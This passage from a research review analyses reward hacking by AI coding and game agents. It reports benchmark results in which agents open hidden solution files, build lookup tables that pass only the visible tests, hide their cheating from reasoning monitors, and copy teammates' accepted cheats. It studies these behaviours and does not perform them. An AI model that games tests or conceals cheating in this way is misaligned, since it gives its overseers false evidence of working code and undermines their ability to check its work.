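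The exploit rate rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170% of its starting value. The average rise was 301% in the three coding settings and 43% in the other five. The larger rise in coding is consistent with the models' reinforcement learning, which included mathematics and coding problems, but the researchers could not tell whether the models had learned to exploit tests during training or had picked up a general style of reasoning that leads to exploits. Some of the earlier models also made too little progress on the harder tasks to reach the exploit. With open weights, researchers could test KL directly by estimating each trained model's KL from its starting point and comparing it with the change in exploit rate.

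### More search with the same weights

Researchers can also make an agent search harder without training it, by having it reason longer before acting. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in six models. All six exploited more at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three, and each model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploitation. The two Claude models exploited at least as much with no reasoning as at any other setting. The effect of reasoning is therefore weak, and a little reasoning may sometimes make a model reconsider an exploit.

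*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) puts coding agents inside a search program that repeatedly prompts them for a new version of the code and selects which version to develop further. The 30 tasks range from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agent can run visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Held-out tests check combinations of those features, all of which the written specification requires. The researchers measure reward hacking as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

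One of their runs, in which the task was to write a C compiler, shows how selection by a proxy can do damage. The search produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table that recognized the visible test programs and returned stored outputs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search selected the table for its higher visible score, and the model's weights never changed during the run.

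An earlier study by the same group, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, measured the effect of longer search on 43 tasks that involve speeding up programs for graphics processors. The agent saw only how fast its code ran in isolation. After 10 search steps, the code ran faster in isolation but did not speed up a full training workload in 26.4% of tasks. After 100 steps, this share was 57.8%. Both figures include code that failed in the full workload. If the steps were independent draws from one policy, the KL divergence would be at most 1.4 nats for keeping the best of 10 and at most 3.6 nats for keeping the best of 100. But each step builds on earlier ones, so these bounds do not apply, and the true divergence is unknown.

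On the larger *SpecBench* tasks, more search had less consistent effects. The typical gap never disappeared, and the largest gaps often grew. The typical gap grew late in the search under two of the three search methods and stayed roughly flat under the third, which always kept the best version so far.

### Longer and harder tasks

Thaman joined steps into chains of up to seven, in which each step needs the output of earlier ones. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, became somewhat more common up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. The average rate at five steps was 8.1%, or about five of the 65 chains run at that length (five for each of 13 models), so this pattern is uncertain. The fifth step is also the first that the grader checks against data the agent cannot see, so the jump may reflect the agents' inability to check their own work more than the length of the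 task.

The evidence on task difficulty is better. Thaman wrote harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same shortcuts. A successful honest run took a median of 23 tool calls on the harder versions, compared with 12 on the originals, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models.

Two studies that planted exploits had similar results. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave agents text games and a file system that contained the solution and the game's source code, which had a deliberate bug. A program recorded whenever an agent opened the solution or used the bug. For most of the five models and three games, agents did so more often as the researchers made the game harder, for example by cutting the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two.

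*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the method to newer models and 89 programming and system tasks, leaving each task's reference solution and tests in a folder the agent could open. With no warning about shortcuts, GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5% of runs, GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. With a general warning, agents still opened the files more often on harder tasks. In half of the runs with an exploit, the first access came in the first quarter of the run, so this kind of exploit evidently did not require a long task. Opening a file is not always an attempt to deceive. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the reference solution, told the user it had done so, and offered to redo the task without it.

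*SpecBench* appears to provide the strongest evidence on length. For every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution, the 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 percentage points. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and a gap is not necessarily an exploit. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found few deliberate exploits. In the most common failure, the agent wrote separate code for each feature and never made the parts work together. One database with this problem passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Outside the benchmark, a compiler that an AI model wrote under human supervision had a gap of 14.5 points, mainly because it accepted invalid programs that its developers' tests had never included.

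Such failures are closer to extremal than to adversarial Goodhart, since the visible tests stop being a good guide even though no one is looking for their flaws. When the researchers added visible tests that combine features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. The trend with length may mostly reflect how hard it is to make a large program work as a whole.

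### Attempts that take dozens of steps

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu et al., 2026) tested agents on much longer tasks, including rewriting large programs in another language and building copies of commercial web services. Each of the 20 tasks would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. Thirteen combinations of model and agent software attempted each task five times, for 1,300 runs. A language model read the record of every run and scored how suspicious it was. In 13.8% of runs the agent took at least one step towards an exploit, and in 10.2% it submitted work that contained one. None of these submissions earned any reward.

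These were attempted exploits, because they did not raise the proxy score. Before releasing the benchmark, the researchers used another agent to look for ways to cheat and blocked the ones it found, so the zero reflects their defences as well as the agents' skill. It also covers only the exploits the judge could recognize. The researchers treat their rates as lower bounds.

Several exploit attempts took 30 to 40 steps or more, which shows that current agents can pursue an exploit well beyond the few steps of the camera-blocking task in the MONA experiments. Attempts used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task, so an agent under pressure to finish quickly would have a reason to try them. But all 20 tasks are long, so the study cannot show whether agents attempt more exploits on long tasks than on short ones.

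An exploit that takes few tokens can still require a large KL divergence. Suppose an exploit takes 35 steps, and at each one the reference policy would continue with probability one half. A policy that always carries out the exploit then has a KL of at least 35·ln 2, or about 24 nats, more than twice the 10 nats that OpenAI described as typical for summarization. The divergence would be small only if the first few steps led the reference policy to continue by itself, as it did in the silent-teacher experiment. A limit on total KL works best against exploits that need many separate departures from normal behaviour.

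### Stronger models that exploit less

Several results contradict the prediction that exploitation rises with capability. In *SpecBench*, models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and held-out tests. Nearly all models passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gaps differed because stronger models did better on the held-out tests. This is weaker evidence that stronger models are less inclined to cheat, because when visible scores are near their maximum, any improvement in honest programming narrows the gap.

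Thaman's results are more informative, because they record success and exploitation separately. The table shows six of the 13 models.

| Model | Task success | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
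| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 succeeded almost equally often, but o3 used exploits in about one in eight evaluations, while Claude Opus 4.5 used none in the standard evaluations. Exploit rates varied similarly in *SWE-Marathon*, where GPT-5.5 submitted an exploit in 26.0% of its 200 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%.

The game environments show little connection between skill and exploitation. Roth and colleagues ran 12 models on 21 games and report how often, on average, each model won without an exploit and how often it used one. The correlation between the two averages is about 0.3, and it falls to about 0.1 without Gemma 4, the weakest player. Each model played each game only a few times, so noise could hide a modest relationship, but a strong one would probably be visible.

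### Finding an exploit and choosing to use it

The conflicting results make more sense if one separates an agent's ability to find an exploit from its disposition to use one:

P(exploit) = P(find) · P(use, once found).

Suppose a weak model finds a loophole in 20% of runs and uses it in half of those, for an exploit rate of 10%. A stronger model finds it in 80% of runs. If it is equally willing to use the loophole, its exploit rate is 40%. But if its developers have trained it against cheating, so that it uses only 5% of the loopholes it finds, its exploit rate is 4%. The measured rate then falls as capability rises, even though the stronger model is four times as likely to find the loophole. The claim about search capability concerns how often a model finds loopholes, but most of these studies measure only how often it exploits them.

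Roth and colleagues varied the first factor in Wordle by hiding the solution file at six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the instructions gave the file's location. At the hardest, the file was encrypted in a crowded file system, with the key in a separate folder. The average exploit rate fell steadily as the file became harder to reach. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened it every time at the easiest level and never at any other. At the second level, they only had to list the contents of their own folder, which is well within their ability, so the drop may reflect how little they explored.

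This result fits the claim that search matters, but it also fits the case for KL. A reference policy would normally open a well-hidden file less often than an obvious one, so a policy that always opens the hidden file diverges more from the reference. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need two exploits that are equally rare under the reference policy but differ in how easily an optimizer can find them.

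The terminal experiments varied the second factor by changing the instructions while keeping the weights and file locations the same. A general warning to avoid unintended solutions lowered the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 34.5% to 15.9%, and an instruction not to open files with solutions or tests lowered it to zero. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the general warning raised the rate from 47.7% to 59.8%, and the model still opened the folder in 16.3% of runs after an explicit ban.

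A model's disposition to cheat also depends on the kind of exploit. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni ran four of their models on two other benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where one test contradicts the specification, so an agent can pass only by violating it, every model cheated on at least 78% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another set of programming problems, none cheated on more than 2%. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four on the terminal tasks and least often on ImpossibleBench. A low cheating rate on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on another.

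Training against cheating is a plausible explanation for the Claude models' low exploit rates, but outside researchers cannot confirm it without knowing how Anthropic trained the models. Such training may also leave the ability to cheat intact. The two Claude 4.5 models that Thaman tested used no exploits on standard tasks and a few on hard ones. These increases are too small to be statistically significant on their own, though they match the pattern in the other 11 models. In training experiments by Beigi and colleagues, a model that had largely stopped exploiting tests quickly resumed once the faulty tests returned.

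A low measured rate of cheating can also mean that a model has learned to hide it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes earlier research in which developers penalized reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong optimization, agents kept cheating but concealed it in their written reasoning. A judge that relies on this reasoning might miss the cheating, but a program that records file accesses would still detect it.

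### Cheating copied from a teammate

Vaid's own experiments changed what an agent saw without changing the model. Each agent received a programming problem from ImpossibleBench in which one visible test was wrong, so no correct solution could pass it. The instructions forbade code written specially for the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. A program flagged suspected cheating, and language models checked the flagged cases without being shown the experimental condition.

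Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record, which showed each teammate's code and whether the automatic tests had accepted it. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These agents saw whatever their teammates happened to submit, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how easy their problems were to cheat on. In another experiment, Vaid controlled the record. With no cheat in the record, 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, and a single accepted cheat raised this to 96%. With GPT-4.1 agents, the same change raised the rate from 9% to 86%, and with GPT-5.6 Terra agents, the rate rose from 17% to 58%. The 44% is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone, probably because one sentence in the instructions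 said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated.

The record could affect both factors in the formula by showing a working method and by making that method seem acceptable, and both effects seem to matter. Agents copied the same cheat far more often when the record marked it as accepted than when it was marked as rejected or left unlabeled. Yet after an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 could see a working cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test every time. It almost certainly knew the method, so the difference lies in its disposition.

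Vaid states that every agent used a released model with fixed weights. Vaid did not measure KL divergence, but fixed weights imply that the model's policy was the same in every condition, so the KL divergence between conditions was zero. Only the history given to the agent differed. The two groups had cheating rates of 94% and 4%, and the KL divergence between those yes-or-no records is about 2.8 nats. A KL penalty would not register this difference, because it compares two policies given the same history.

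Other results support the view that the change came from the context. In one experiment, agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The results do not show how often such cheating would start in ordinary use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

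This result bears on the rival view that a policy close to a trusted one is safe. It doesn't show that KL understated the pressure of training, because nobody optimized the model between the two conditions. Suppose developers had tested GPT-5.6 Luna alone, judged a 7% cheating rate tolerable and used the model as their reference policy. A new policy with zero KL from it would also cheat 94% of the time in a team whose record includes an accepted cheat. A reference policy that behaved like Claude Opus 5.5 would offer more protection, although 84 honest runs only show, with 95% confidence, that its cheating rate in that situation is below about 3.5%.
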